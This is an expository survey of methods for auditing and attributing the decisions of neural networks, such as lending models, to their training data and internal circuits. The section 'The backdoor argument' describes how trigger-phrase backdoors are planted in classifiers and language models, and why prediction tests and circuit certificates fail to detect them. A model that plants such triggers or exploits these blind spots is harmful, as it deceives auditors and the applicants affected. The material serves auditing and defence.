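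Researchers call such a group a circuit, and they find it by intervening on the network. For example, a language model might read "Mary and John went to a shop, and John gave a drink to", where the next word should be "Mary". In a second sentence, Mary gives the drink, so the next word should be "John". The researchers run the model on both sentences, copy the outputs of a few attention heads from the second run into the first, and check whether the model now gives "John" a higher probability than "Mary". If it does for more than 90% of sentence pairs, those heads are sufficient to carry the answer.

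Nobody can try every possible pair, so He and colleagues ask how many interventions would justify a claim about a circuit. Their certificate is a rule for when to stop testing and assert the claim, and it asserts a false claim at most 5% of the time. Any such rule that is sure to assert a true claim eventually needs, on average, at least

$$N \ge \frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{D^*}$$

interventions, where α is the permitted error rate. D* measures how much information each intervention gives to separate the actual network from the most similar one for which the claim would be false. For one group of heads with a true success rate μ and a threshold τ, it is

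$$D^* = \mu \ln\frac{\mu}{\tau} + (1-\mu)\ln\frac{1-\mu}{1-\tau}$$

With a threshold of 90%, a group that succeeds 95% of the time needs at least 180 interventions, and one that succeeds 91% of the time needs about 5,200. Auditors who skip this calculation and rely on an average can easily accept false claims. When He and colleagues averaged over 100 prompts, they accepted claims that were false by half a percentage point 38% of the time, and with 2,000 prompts they still did so 16% of the time.

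They then audited seven chat models with 0.4 to 7.6 billion parameters. The tasks were completing sentences like the one about Mary and John, recalling capital cities and answering multiple-choice questions. Before each audit, they registered the claim (that at most a certain number of heads is enough) and a prediction of how many interventions the audit would take. They certified 220 of 223 claims, using between 32 and about 45,000 interventions each, and 89% of the counts fell within the predicted range.

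Showing that no smaller circuit would be enough takes more work, because the auditor has to rule out every smaller group of heads. Ruling out all pairs took 100,000 to 300,000 interventions per model. Some of the resulting minimums are exact. A model with 1.5 billion parameters needs two heads to recall capitals, while a smaller and a larger model from the same family, which are just as accurate, need three.

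This is strong evidence about the models themselves, since it comes from changing their computations and has a known error rate. But the certificates concern success rates over many prompts, so they can't show what happened in an individual applicant's case. If three heads carry the answer in more than 90% of cases, hers could still be an exception. An auditor could run the same intervention on her form, but the result would show only which heads mattered, not why they make her postcode count against her.

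### Reading past cases from the final layer

In *Do Neural Networks Preserve Case Structure?*, Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026) look for past cases in the finished model. They need the training data but no record of the training run. They start from case-based decision theory, which the economists Gilboa and Schmeidler proposed in 1995. In this theory, a decision-maker rates each possible action by how well it turned out in past cases and gives more weight to the more relevant ones.

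The method takes the values in the network's last hidden layer, φ(x), as a summary of each case. It then fits a new linear model on those summaries, which predicts the return from each action, such as the profit from approving a loan. The fitted score for action a is a sum over past cases:

$$\hat Q(x,a) = \sum_i \alpha_i(x) \, r_i(a), \qquad \alpha_i(x) = \phi(x_i)^\top G^{-1} \phi(x)$$

Here r_i(a) is the return from action a in case i, and G is the sum of φφᵀ over all training cases. The coefficient α_i is the same for every action, so a past borrower who has a weight of 0.01 when the lender considers approval has the same weight when it considers refusal.

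The sum is exact for the fitted model if the summaries contain no redundant dimensions, and a small penalty on large weights removes that requirement. Using the sum to explain the original network's decision is harder to justify. The fitted model must at least choose the same action as the network, and Yan and colleagues prove that it does if its winning margin is more than twice the largest gap between the two models' scores. The coefficients must also all be zero or positive to be read as the relevance of past cases, because the theory has no negative relevance.

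The agreement between the two models is good. On a task built from 30,000 real credit-card records, with a choice between reducing, maintaining and increasing credit, the fitted model agreed with the network on 95.3% of customers. The margin test guaranteed agreement for 79.9%. (The researchers constructed the returns themselves, so this is not a test of a real lender's decisions.)

Yan and colleagues examined the relevance condition most closely in a task about bidding in an electricity market, where it failed completely. All 250 decisions they checked had some negative coefficients, and on average 44% of the coefficients were negative. The sums were still valid, but they accept that the coefficients can't serve as relevance in the theory's sense.

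Even positive coefficients can mislead. Suppose the last layer reduces each borrower to one number, three past borrowers have the values 1, 2 and 3, and a new applicant has the value 2. The past borrowers' coefficients are 0.14, 0.29 and 0.43, so the one with the same value as the applicant counts for less than the one with the highest value.

A short list of cases can also mislead. For one bidding decision, Yan and colleagues list the three strongest supporting cases and the three strongest opposing ones. Together, these six contribute −0.70 to the margin of the chosen bid, while the thousands of unlisted cases contribute 8.70.

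A large coefficient also doesn't show that the case caused the decision. When Yan and colleagues removed the ten strongest supporting cases and refitted the linear model, the normalised margin fell by only 0.0019, and the confidence interval included zero. They didn't retrain the network, so even this test doesn't measure how those cases affected the earlier layers during training. The method's advantage is its speed. With 500 cases and a last layer of 16 units, it computed the contributions to a decision in about a hundredth of a millisecond.

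### Networks that return a training example

*Provenance Networks* (Kayyam, Gopal and Lewis, 2025) trains a model to link its inputs to training examples. The network has a shared body and two output branches. One branch classifies the input. The other, the index branch, has an output for each training example and learns to identify which example the network has been given. For a new image, the index branch returns the training images it rates as the best matches.

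They also tried a version with only the index branch, which finds the best-matching training image and outputs that image's label. During training, they sometimes replaced an image's own index with that of another image of the same class, so that the network would not merely memorise. The table gives the results when they did this half the time.

| Images | Two branches: correct class | Two branches: recognises its own training images | Index branch only: correct class |
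|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 99.1% | 98.2% | 98.8% |
| Clothing | 96.0% | 98.7% | 90.3% |
| CIFAR-10 (10 kinds of object) | 83.2% | 99.4% | 65.1% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 kinds) | 37.1% | 99.2% | 17.0% |
| Dog breeds | 82.6% | 46.1% | 9.3% |

The middle column measures memory, meaning whether the network recognises images it has already trained on. A new image has no correct index, so the closest test is whether the example the network returns belongs to the right class. In an experiment with 30% of the digit data, the returned example was from the right class 79.7% of the time, while the classifying branch was right 98.9% of the time. So for roughly one digit in five, the network gave the right answer but supported it with an example of a different digit.

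In the two-branch network, the returned example does not produce the classification. The branches share their early layers but compute their outputs separately, so deleting the index branch after training would leave every classification unchanged. Kayyam and colleagues describe the returned image as the one most likely to have contributed to the prediction, but they did not retrain the network without it to test this, so their evidence shows only that the image resembles the input.

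The single-branch version has a stronger claim to traceability because its answer is the label of the retrieved image, so changing that label would change the answer. A lender using such a network could truthfully tell an applicant that it declined her because it matched her to a particular past defaulter. The match itself would still depend on everything else in training. The version's accuracy on harder images is also far too low for practical use.

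Size is another problem. For 60,000 digits, the single-branch network has about 129 million parameters, 123 million of them in the last layer. A lender with ten million past loans would need over 20 billion parameters in a last layer of the same width. Kayyam and colleagues suggest indexing only a representative subset, but the network could then never return the omitted records.

The index branch also weakens privacy. After enough training, its confidence almost perfectly separated training images from new ones. In lending, someone could use its confidence to find out whether a particular person was a past borrower.

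### Language models that name their source

Returning one example per answer makes less sense for language models, whose behaviour usually reflects patterns across whole datasets. Mo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *DEBUGLM*, therefore give every dataset a tag and teach the model to report it. The model trains on each example in its ordinary form and again with a secret marker before the question and the dataset's tag after the answer. The combined loss is

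$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{standard}} + \beta \, \mathcal{L}_{\text{debug}}$$

where β sets the importance of learning the tags. Users who don't include the marker get normal answers, and developers who do include it get the tag as well. With further training, developers can also put a dataset's tag in the prompt to make the model refuse questions related to that dataset.

Mo and colleagues tested this on two models with eight billion parameters each. They fine-tuned each model on four datasets, including medical questions and facts about fictitious authors. They then used reinforcement learning on a fifth, a set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge. On held-out questions, the models named the right dataset about 96% of the time. A separate classifier with one billion parameters, given only the answers, was right 98% and 99% of the time for the two models.

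The classifier's success shows that one can usually guess the dataset from the text alone. Mo and colleagues argue that their models do more than that, because they still gave mostly correct tags when the answers were single letters, whereas the outside methods failed. But those methods were given only the letter, while the tagged model also had the question and could have guessed the dataset from its topic.

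Another result suggests that the tags often don't identify the cause. Before any of this training, one of the models, Qwen-3-8B, already answered 77.1% of the hazardous-knowledge questions correctly. Afterwards it answered 78.2% correctly and attributed all of them to the fine-tuning dataset. Most of that knowledge presumably came from its original training data, which has no tag, so the model can't attribute answers to it.

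The fictitious authors are a better test because the model could have learned about them only from the fine-tuning data. Mo and colleagues wrote new questions that combined facts from different training examples, and both models gave the right tag every time, so in this case the reported source was where the knowledge came from. However, they did not leave out a dataset and retrain, so it remains unknown how reliable the tags are when several sources teach the same thing. If a lender had a tag for each branch, the network might name the northern branch just because the applicant lives in the north.

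Tagging adds a modest amount of running time. On one model, generating an answer with its tag took 1.46 seconds, compared with 0.95 seconds for an ordinary answer and 1.56 seconds for an ordinary answer plus the separate classifier. The effect on general ability may be more serious. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, Llama-3-8B fell from 58.6% to 52.1%, though Qwen-3-8B lost only 1.4 points. Some of the loss may come from the fine-tuning itself, because the comparison is with the original models.

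Developers also have to add the tags during training, so the method can't help with existing models. Mo and colleagues warn that someone could deliberately train a model to report false sources.

### Tracing the developers' decisions

Engineers who write safety-critical software traditionally link each requirement to the code that implements it, so that an inspector can trace a fault back to a design choice. This doesn't work for a neural network because no individual weight implements a requirement. An older proposal is to trace the developers' decisions instead. The record would cover who selected the data, how they labelled it, why they chose the architecture and when they decided to stop training.

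Suppose an attribution method finds that forty loans from one branch raised an applicant's score. A decision log might show that an analyst had counted any payment more than a week late at that branch as a default. That would identify the mistake and the person who can correct it. The log needs no extra computing and works for a model of any size, but it can't establish that the mistake affected this applicant. It also omits any decisions that nobody thought to write down.

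### The backdoor argument

Those who favour examining training point to sabotage through backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that appear only when the input contains a particular trigger. A dishonest employee could train a lender's network to approve anyone whose form includes an odd phrase under "purpose of loan". Applications without the phrase, including test cases, would get normal decisions.

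Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis (2026), in *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification*, prove that tests of a model's predictions can miss such a fault. They imagine two models that differ only in the weight on one input, which is zero in the sound model and large in the compromised one. If that input is always zero in the test data, the two models make identical predictions, so no measure of accuracy or confidence can distinguish them. When the input becomes active in use, the compromised model makes wrong predictions. An auditor who can inspect the weights would see the difference.

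Shakhovska and colleagues also planted a rare phrase in the training data of a simple classifier that predicts which Telegram messages people will forward widely. As they increased the share of poisoned messages, the attack's success rate rose from 28% to 88%, while the model's measured accuracy rose from 73% to 89%. The only sign of a problem was an increase from 0.10 to 0.18 in a measure of how far the basis for the model's predictions had shifted. The model would still have passed by the standard they use in their other experiments, where the acceptable limit is 0.20.

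In a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, the backdoor worked 99% of the time once a fifth of one class's training examples contained the trigger. Neither the prediction tests nor the check of the model's explanations detected it, because both used inputs without the trigger. The circuit certificates have the same weakness, since they apply only to the kinds of prompts the auditor samples.

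Shakhovska and colleagues conclude that auditors need access to the model's internal structure. Their example also suggests why examining its training history could help, though they don't argue for this. In a linear model, training examples in which an input is zero can't move that input's weight through the loss. So if the weight has become large, either some training example contained the trigger or somebody changed the parameters directly, and a complete training record would show which.

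For a larger network, an auditor would have to know which decisions to trace. Tracing an ordinary refusal wouldn't reveal a backdoor that didn't affect it, and Zhang and colleagues found that scattered poisoned examples are hard to find even in a trace. The record is most useful after someone notices a suspicious approval, because tracing that approval could lead to the examples that trained the network to respond to the trigger.

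Theoretical work in cryptography strengthens the case against relying on the finished model. Under standard assumptions, a dishonest developer can give certain kinds of model a backdoor that no efficient test can detect, even with access to all the parameters. Checking the training data may not be enough either, since the developer can tamper with the supposedly random numbers that set the starting parameters. An auditor would also need a record of those numbers and some assurance that the developer had not invented it, such as a cryptographic or replay-based proof of training.

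## Whether the decompositions are faithful

Even when the training record is genuine and complete, and every entry in an exact sum over training events is correct, an auditor can still be wrong about why the lender declined an applicant. An explanation is faithful only in relation to a stated question, and an exact sum settles a rather narrow one.

### Contributions and causes

In the two-example model, A's accounting contribution was 0.1988, but removing A lowers the final output by only 0.0423, from 0.3123 to 0.27.

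The other 0.1565 is hidden in B's entry. Because A had increased the model's error on B, the update on B lowered the output by 0.3865 instead of 0.23. For any example z,

$$f(x) - f_{-z}(x) = C_z + \sum_{k \neq z} \left( C_k - C'_k \right)$$

where f₋z is the model trained without z, C_k is the accounting contribution of example k in the actual run, and C′_k is its contribution in the run without z. (If training uses weight decay, its entries change too and belong in the sum.) For A, this is 0.1988 + (−0.3865 + 0.2300) = 0.0423.

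The account contains C_z. The rest of the formula is the effect z had by changing what the model later learned from other examples, and the account lists that effect under those examples. Separating it out requires the contributions C′ from a run that never took place.

If the lender declines everyone with an output above 0.3, A's small effect decides the case, because the applicant is refused at 0.3123 but would have been approved at 0.27 without A. B has the largest entry, but it worked in her favour, and without it the lender would still have declined her. If the cut-off is 0.2, removing A wouldn't change the decision. The contributions are the same at both cut-offs, so they can't show on their own whether A caused the refusal.

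The order of training matters too. If the model trains on B first, the output falls to 0.27, and A then raises it to 0.4338. In *Training Memory in Deep Neural Networks*, a survey of how training depends on its own history, Sevetlidis and Pavlidis (2026) note that updates to a neural network generally do not commute, so training on A then B can produce a different model from training on B then A.

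| Question about the two-example model | Answer |
|---|---|
| How far did the output rise during the update on A? | 0.1988 |
| How much did A raise the final output, given that B came afterwards? | 0.0423 |
| How much would A have raised it if B had come first? | 0.1638 |
| How much does A raise it on average over both orders? | 0.1030 |
| How much higher would the output be with both examples but B first? | 0.1215 |

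A developer studying how the model learned would want the figure 0.1988, and a declined applicant would want 0.0423. A regulator interested in the lender's procedure would want 0.1030 if the lender shuffles its data at random.

### Choices inside the sum

An additive account also depends on conventions, and different conventions can give different accounts that all add up.

Training on example A alone would raise the output by 0.1988, and training on example B alone would lower it by 0.23. These effects sum to a fall of 0.0313, but training on both lowered the output by 0.1877. The extra fall of 0.1565 comes from the interaction between the two examples, and nothing in the training record determines which of them it belongs to.

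| Rule for dividing the total | A | B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each example gets the change during its own update | 0.1988 | −0.3865 | −0.1877 |
| B gets what it would do alone, and A gets the rest | 0.0423 | −0.2300 | −0.1877 |
| The average of these two rules | 0.1205 | −0.3083 | −0.1877 |

The average is the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff. Exact accounting uses the rule in the top row, which assigns the whole interaction to the later example. That is a sensible way to describe a sequence of events, but it is a convention.

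The split between modules can be just as arbitrary. In the two-parameter model, 0.1401 of the fall in output came through v. Swapping the starting values, so that w = 0.5 and v = 1, gives the same output for every input at every point in training, but now 0.1401 of the fall comes through w. Real networks also have many parameter settings that compute the same function, so a statement that a refusal came "mainly through the last layer" may not hold for an equivalent network.

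The starting model is also a choice. An auditor whose records begin after the update on A would start the account at 0.6988 and attribute the whole change to B. The sum would still be exact, but it would omit A's contribution. Similarly, when a lender fine-tunes a supplier's network, the account starts from that network and omits the effects of the supplier's data.

Eichin and colleagues also chose not to divide AdamW's running average of squared gradients among examples, so their decomposition can miss large effects that one example has on another's update. If a parameter's gradient is 3 on one example and 1 on the next, and the average fades very slowly, the average is 5 at the second step. Ignoring momentum, AdamW then divides the second gradient by the square root of 5, about 2.24. Without the earlier example it would have divided by 1, so the earlier example more than halves the later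 one's effect.

The separate entries for weight decay may also be large. In the final phase of the grokking experiment, they outweighed the entries for the training data, so a list of influential training sums would have left out much of what was changing the network. That experiment used unusually strong weight decay. Some networks also keep running averages of their internal values, which Sevetlidis and Pavlidis count as part of the hidden state of training. These averages affect outputs, but gradient updates do not change them, so a complete account would need entries for them too.

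Percentages of the net change are misleading when positive and negative contributions partly cancel. In the two-example model, B contributes 206% of the net change and A contributes −106%. An auditor should report the positive and negative totals separately instead.

### The removal test for exact accounting

Eichin and colleagues write that their framework "is not designed to provide causal explanations", and warn that anyone who reads its scores as causal claims could reach wrong conclusions or support misguided policies.

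They nevertheless tested whether the scores predict the effect of removing data. They retrained their digit reader on 1,000 random subsets, each containing between 50% and 99.9% of its 5,120 training images, and calculated the linear datamodeling score (LDS). They did the same for the cat-and-dog network with half the data removed.

On the cat-and-dog network, the exact account scored 0.06, while TracIn and TRAK each scored 0.05. All three are close to useless, and the difference is too small to matter. On the digit reader, the exact account did about as well as TracIn. TRAK did better than both except when only 0.1% of the images were missing, where the exact account scored highest. Eichin and colleagues call that setting leave-one-out, although about five of the 5,120 images are missing.

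They attribute the low scores to the fact that the LDS concerns the average training run, while their account describes one particular run. That may be part of the reason, since randomness limits what any method can score. But the two-example model involves no randomness, and A's contribution is still almost five times its effect. A test with every random choice fixed would be fairer, but there is no strong reason to expect the exact account to do well on it.

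### Why influence functions disagree with retraining

Influence functions do aim to estimate removal effects, so poor agreement with retraining is a more direct problem for them. Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, tested them on networks of increasing size, starting with one small enough to calculate the Hessian exactly. On that network, the rank correlation between estimated and actual effects was 0.97 with weight decay and 0.51 without it, so approximating the Hessian can't be the only source of error.

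For larger networks, they picked a test image, selected the 40 training images with the highest estimated influence, and retrained the network without each one in turn. The table gives the correlations for networks that classify handwritten digits.

| Network | Test image with the highest loss | Test image with median loss | Highest loss, no weight decay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network (2,600 parameters) | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.41 |
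| LeNet (44,000 parameters) | 0.83 | 0.28 | 0.18 |
| VGG13 | 0.34 | 0.29 | 0.38 |
| ResNet18 | 0.49 | 0.39 | 0.14 |
| ResNet50 | 0.24 | 0.29 | 0.08 |

Each figure comes from a single test image, so the table is only a rough guide. Depth and weight decay don't fully explain the results. On CIFAR-10 photographs, ResNet18 reached 0.64 with weight decay and 0.72 without it. The large gap between LeNet's results for two test images is more worrying for an audit, because it means a method can work for one applicant and fail for the next.

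Basu and colleagues also tried ImageNet, with 1.2 million training images, and found correlations below 0.15, but the retraining here was unreliable. They retrained by training the finished network for two more passes through the data. When they did this without removing any images, the loss on one test image fell by 0.679, so the extra training could easily have outweighed the effect of removing one image.

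Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, proposed that influence functions are fragile because they approximate something other than retraining. Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, considered the reason still unclear and re-examined the procedures researchers use to validate the method.

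"If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?" divides the disagreement between influence functions and retraining into five parts. First, influence functions describe a small movement away from the finished network, while retraining usually begins from the original random parameters and may end up somewhere else entirely. Second, the formula needs a damping term to make the Hessian invertible, which has the same effect as penalising movement away from the finished parameters. Third, training often stops before reaching a minimum, so retraining mixes the effect of removing an example with the effect of training for longer. The other two parts are approximation errors, which arise because the formula is linear and software only approximates the inverse Hessian. On models ranging from small classifiers to a two-layer language model, the first three parts accounted for most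 of the disagreement.

Bae and colleagues then define the quantity that influence functions do approximate, the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). It is the set of parameters that minimises

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} D_i\big(f_\theta(x_i), f_{\theta^s}(x_i)\big) \; - \; \frac{1}{N}\,\ell(z;\theta) \; + \; \frac{\lambda}{2}\,\lVert\theta-\theta^s\rVert^2$$

where θˢ is the finished network's parameters. The first term penalises changes to the predictions on the training data. D is a Bregman divergence, which for squared error is simply half the squared difference between the new and old predictions, so the true labels drop out. The second term rewards a worse fit to example z, and the third keeps the parameters close to where they were.

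The two-example model shows how different this is from retraining. With almost no damping, the influence function predicts that removing A will lower the output by 0.338. The PBRF gives a fall of 0.422, while retraining gives 0.042. If the lender had trained until the model settled, the output would have been 0.4 with A and 0 without it, a fall of 0.4. The influence function is therefore roughly right about a fully trained model that the lender never built, and eight times too large for the model it did build. (The example is extreme, because A is half the training data.)

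Bae and colleagues removed 20 random examples, one at a time, from networks trained on handwritten digits. They correlated the influence estimates with three measures of the change in test loss.

| Network | Retraining from the original start | Retraining from the finished network | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-hidden-layer network | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
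| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

The retraining columns are very imprecise because they use only 20 examples, but their contrast with the last column is too large to be chance. The rank correlations with the PBRF were lower for some networks, including LeNet, at 0.52. Bae and colleagues did not find the strong effect of depth that Basu and colleagues reported. The two teams also disagree about whether retraining from the finished network is close to retraining from scratch, as Basu and colleagues had found.

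Later work has largely accepted the new interpretation. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) uses it for language models, and *Steering by Influence* (2026) describes the usual damped formula as exact for the PBRF. Rescuing a method by redefining its target is convenient, but the new target does have uses. Bae and colleagues show that it can identify mislabelled examples, and a lender might want to know how the finished network would change if it fitted one suspicious loan less closely. But the declined applicant asked whether the lender would have approved her if that loan had never been in the data, and the PBRF can't be used to answer that question.

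Even without retraining, a small change to the query can change the influence scores, because the influence formula multiplies a factor that depends on the query by one that doesn't. *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* (2017) shows for a simple network that this sensitivity increases with the number of inputs. A credit file with many fields could have the same problem, so an auditor should check whether rounding the applicant's income reorders the list of influential loans.

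### Chance in training

Retraining with a different random seed can change a prediction more than removing a training example does. Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, measured this by treating the effect of removing an example as a random variable. They trained ten networks with each example and ten without it, and kept the last five checkpoints of each run. For each pair of training and test images, they tested whether the average effect differed from zero.

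Nguyen and colleagues mainly used the p-value, the probability of a result at least as large as the one observed if the training example had no effect. With 150 training images of handwritten digits, the average p-value was 0.025 when only the batches varied between runs and 0.331 when the starting parameters varied. With 500 photographs, the averages were 0.487 and 0.692. Noise therefore hid most individual effects, even though each image was a far larger share of the data than one loan would be for a lender. A few pairs of training and test images showed a clear effect in every experiment, and Nguyen and colleagues advise trusting attribution only for pairs like these.

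An average of 0.692 is odd, because pure noise would give about 0.5. This is probably because the test compares every network trained with the example to every network trained without it. The two groups shared their starting parameters, so comparing only runs with the same starting parameters would have cancelled some of the noise. Real effects may therefore be somewhat easier to detect than these figures suggest.

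### Scoring the whole distribution

*Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid et al., 2025) treats randomness in training as part of what an attribution should explain. Because of this randomness, training on a dataset produces a distribution of possible models, and removing an example changes the distribution of their outputs. The paper defines an example's influence as the difference between the output distributions with and without it. This can be measured by comparing their means or variances, or by the Wasserstein distance, which is how far one would have to move the outcomes to turn one distribution into the other.

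The most influential example can differ between these measures. In an artificial regression task, removing data point 30 changed the average prediction the most. Removing point 31 changed the average only modestly but made the predictions vary far more between runs, and it was the most influential point by Wasserstein distance. Removing certain handwritten digits also reduced the variance while hardly changing the mean, which retraining confirmed. The LDS depends only on the mean, so a method can score well on it while missing changes in variance.

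For an applicant near the cut-off, the variance can matter more than the mean. Suppose her estimated risk averages 20% across possible training runs and the cut-off is 22%. Assuming a normal distribution, about 2% of runs would lead to a refusal if the standard deviation were one percentage point, and about 25% would if it were three. A past loan that tripled the standard deviation from one point to three without changing the average would have a mean influence of zero, but it would make her refusal about eleven times as likely.

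Mlodozeniec and colleagues offer a different explanation for the trouble with influence functions. They describe removing one example as "not broken, just noisy", because the effect is too small for a single retraining to reveal. Bae and colleagues think influence functions estimate something other than the effect of retraining without the example. Repeating each retraining many times would help to separate the two explanations, because averaging reduces noise but wouldn't remove a difference in what is being estimated.

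Mlodozeniec and colleagues also prove that, even if the loss is not convex, unrolling converges to the influence function plus a component in directions where the loss is flat, provided training settles into a local minimum and the learning rate decays suitably. In a regression task on the strength of concrete, the two methods' predictions reached a correlation of about 90% late in training, and the extra component was negligible. This supports using the influence function, which takes less compute, for networks that have converged, but many networks stop training well before that. The experiments also used small tasks, so the approach is untested on anything like a large lending network.

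### What newer methods repair

MAGIC and the AdamW version of unrolling follow the actual training updates, so they do not need training to have reached a minimum. This removes the main mismatch that Bae and colleagues identified and helps explain MAGIC's much better scores.

An auditor can now account for chance in training by either holding the training run fixed or estimating effects on the whole distribution of runs. Large removals of training data, long training runs and groups of similar loans remain difficult, even for the newer methods.

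### A test protocol

An auditor can test an attribution for one decision without deciding which method is best in general. The test has to start with a question that retraining could answer, such as "Would this run have led to a refusal if the forty northern loans had carried correct labels?" The auditor should write down the question, and how large a change would count as important, before looking at the attribution scores.

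Next, the auditor fixes either the run or the distribution of runs. To fix one run, the auditor keeps the same starting parameters, data order, optimiser settings and every other random choice. Sevetlidis and Pavlidis recommend logging fingerprints of the data order and checksums of the optimiser's stored averages so that others can verify that these stayed the same. They also warn that common software can give slightly different results on identical runs. A sensible first check is to repeat the training with nothing removed. If the applicant's score changes, the auditor can't attribute a change of that size to the removal of any loan.

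To measure the loans' effect across a distribution of runs, the auditor should pair each run that includes the loans with one that omits them and uses the same random choices. Suppose the score varies between seeds with a standard deviation of three percentage points and the loans shift it by half a point. Detecting that shift reliably would take about 560 independent runs with the loans and another 560 without them. If the scores from paired runs have a correlation of 0.9, about 56 pairs would be enough.

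The auditor then changes the data. Setting a loan's weight in the loss to zero, as Nguyen and colleagues did, is better than deleting its record, because deletion can shift every later loan into a different batch. If the complaint is about a wrong label, the auditor should correct the label instead of removing the loan. When single removals are too noisy, Basu and colleagues suggest testing groups of loans, which also catches redundant ones. The auditor should record the change in the score as well as the decision.

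The auditor needs to compare this result with the effect of removing randomly chosen groups of loans of the same size, with the same mix of outcomes and similar positions in the training run. If removing random loans changes the applicant's score just as much, the trace has not found anything specific to her. The auditor also needs to test the effect of removing the past borrowers who most resemble her, chosen by their application details or by the network's internal values, without using any training history. If that effect is the same as the trace's, the auditor could have found an equally good explanation with a simple search for similar cases.

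## Whether they can be computed for large models

Testing an attribution properly can take dozens of retraining runs. A lender can afford that for a small network, but for a large language model even one extra run is a major expense. An auditor of a large model therefore has to work mostly from the record of the original training run, which can be enormous if it is complete.

### The size of a full account

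With N training steps, D parameters, M training examples and O outputs, the full tensor of influences for one query has N × D × M × O scores. The table compares the small transformer from the grokking study, which sorts sums into 115 possible answers, with EuroLLM-1.7B, a multilingual model that Eichin and colleagues also studied.

| | Grokking transformer | EuroLLM-1.7B |
|---|---|---|
| Steps | 1,939 | about 318,000 |
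| Parameters | about 97,000 | 1.7 billion |
| Training examples | 4,000 sums | about 977 million sequences |
| Outputs | 115 | 1 (the loss) |
| Scores for one query | 9 × 10¹³ | 5 × 10²³ |

(The small transformer's parameter count follows from its layer sizes. The EuroLLM figures assume that all 4 trillion tokens of its training data came in batches of 3,072 sequences, each 4,096 tokens long.)

At four bytes per score, the small transformer's account of a single sum would take up about 350 terabytes. EuroLLM's account would be about six billion times larger. Most of its scores would be close to zero, because a sequence that the model processes once affects only the update that uses it and, through momentum, some later ones. Keeping only one update per sequence would still leave 1.7 × 10¹⁸ scores, or almost 7 exabytes.

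A program doesn't need to store all the scores, because it can add each one to a running total and discard it. The computation then goes mainly into gradients. The exact sum needs the query's average gradient over each update, which Eichin and colleagues calculate from 100 points per update. EuroLLM's training computed gradients for 3,072 sequences per update, so computing 100 more for a query of the same length would add about 3% to the training computation. The auditor also needs the gradients of the training sequences, which means roughly repeating the training run unless somebody saved them. Eichin and colleagues describe the computation their method needs as "often comparable to a single training run".

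The parameters at every step have to be available too. Storing all 318,000 copies of EuroLLM's parameters would take about 2.2 petabytes, and including AdamW's two running averages would triple that. The alternative is to wait until an applicant complains, then repeat the training run exactly and compute the account along the way.

In the small experiments, the analysis took longer than the training. Eichin and colleagues trained and retrained two models in under 5 hours on part of an Nvidia A100 processor. Each full analysis then took about 20 hours on a more powerful H200, and they ran 12, for a total of about 240 hours. The number of test inputs probably explains much of that time, since each one needs its own gradients. When they computed only one score per training image for the digit-recognition model, the exact method took 170 seconds, compared with 114 for TRAK and 100 for TracIn.

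### What each saving hides

Summing training gradients before comparing them with the query's gradient takes less computation and is just as accurate, because the dot product of the query's gradient with the sum equals the sum of the separate dot products. An auditor who wants one figure per branch can therefore add up the gradients of each branch's loans and compare the total with the applicant's gradient. But that figure doesn't show the effects of individual loans, and opposing effects within a branch cancel out. Someone also has to choose the groups before the calculation, possibly before anyone knows which loans are in dispute.

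Using fewer checkpoints reduces accuracy. Eichin and colleagues trained their digit reader for five passes through the data, ranked the updates by how much each changed the loss on a held-out batch, and dropped the lowest-ranked ones. With about 40% of the updates dropped, the sum over the rest still closely matched the network's predictions. A large model would need a far larger reduction in the number of updates. Ranking by average loss could also discard updates that mattered only for a rare type of applicant.

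Gaps between checkpoints also make momentum hard to trace. The optimiser combines past gradients into one running average, which an auditor can't divide among examples without the steps in between. With β₁ at 0.9, a gradient contributes a tenth of its total weight to the update at its own step and the rest to later updates. An auditor could estimate the total by multiplying the first contribution by ten, but this assumes that the query's gradient and the optimiser's step sizes stay the same over the later updates.

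Other savings make the gradients themselves smaller. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *dattri-LLM*, present a software library that starts with an exact method. When a layer multiplies its input by a matrix W, the gradient for one text is

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial W} = \sum_{t} g_t \, a_t^\top$$

where a is the layer's input at token t and g is the gradient at its output. If the text is short, storing these vectors takes less space than storing the matrix. In a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, the matrix has 16.8 million entries, while the vectors for a 128-token text have about 1 million. Above 2,048 tokens the matrix is smaller. The library estimates the cost of each form and picks the cheaper one for every layer and operation.

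Random projection saves much more but is approximate. It multiplies a and g by random matrices that shrink each to, say, 64 numbers, leaving 4,096 for the whole layer. Dot products between gradients remain correct on average, but each has a random error. The error matters most for weak influences, so a decision that depends on thousands of them is hard to trace from projected gradients. The auditor can still compare layers but not individual parameters. Liu and colleagues also tried keeping a random selection of gradient entries. Increasing the selection from 512 to 8,192 entries per layer improved agreement with retraining on all three models they tested, but took two to three times as long.

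Influence functions require the Hessian, unlike the exact sum. For the same layer, a full Hessian would have 2.8 × 10¹⁴ entries. K-FAC, the simpler method behind EK-FAC, replaces it with two matrices of 16.8 million entries each. It treats the layer's inputs and output gradients as independent and ignores interactions between layers. If removing a loan from the training data changed the first layer, and the last layer adjusted to compensate, the estimate would miss that adjustment.

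### The EuroLLM study

Eichin and colleagues combined early summing with sparse checkpoints to analyse EuroLLM-1.7B, using 37 checkpoints from the first phase of its training. At each checkpoint, they drew a new batch of 3,072 sequences, with the same mix of 35 languages as the original batches, and made a single update. They then decomposed the effect of that update on the loss for another unseen batch.

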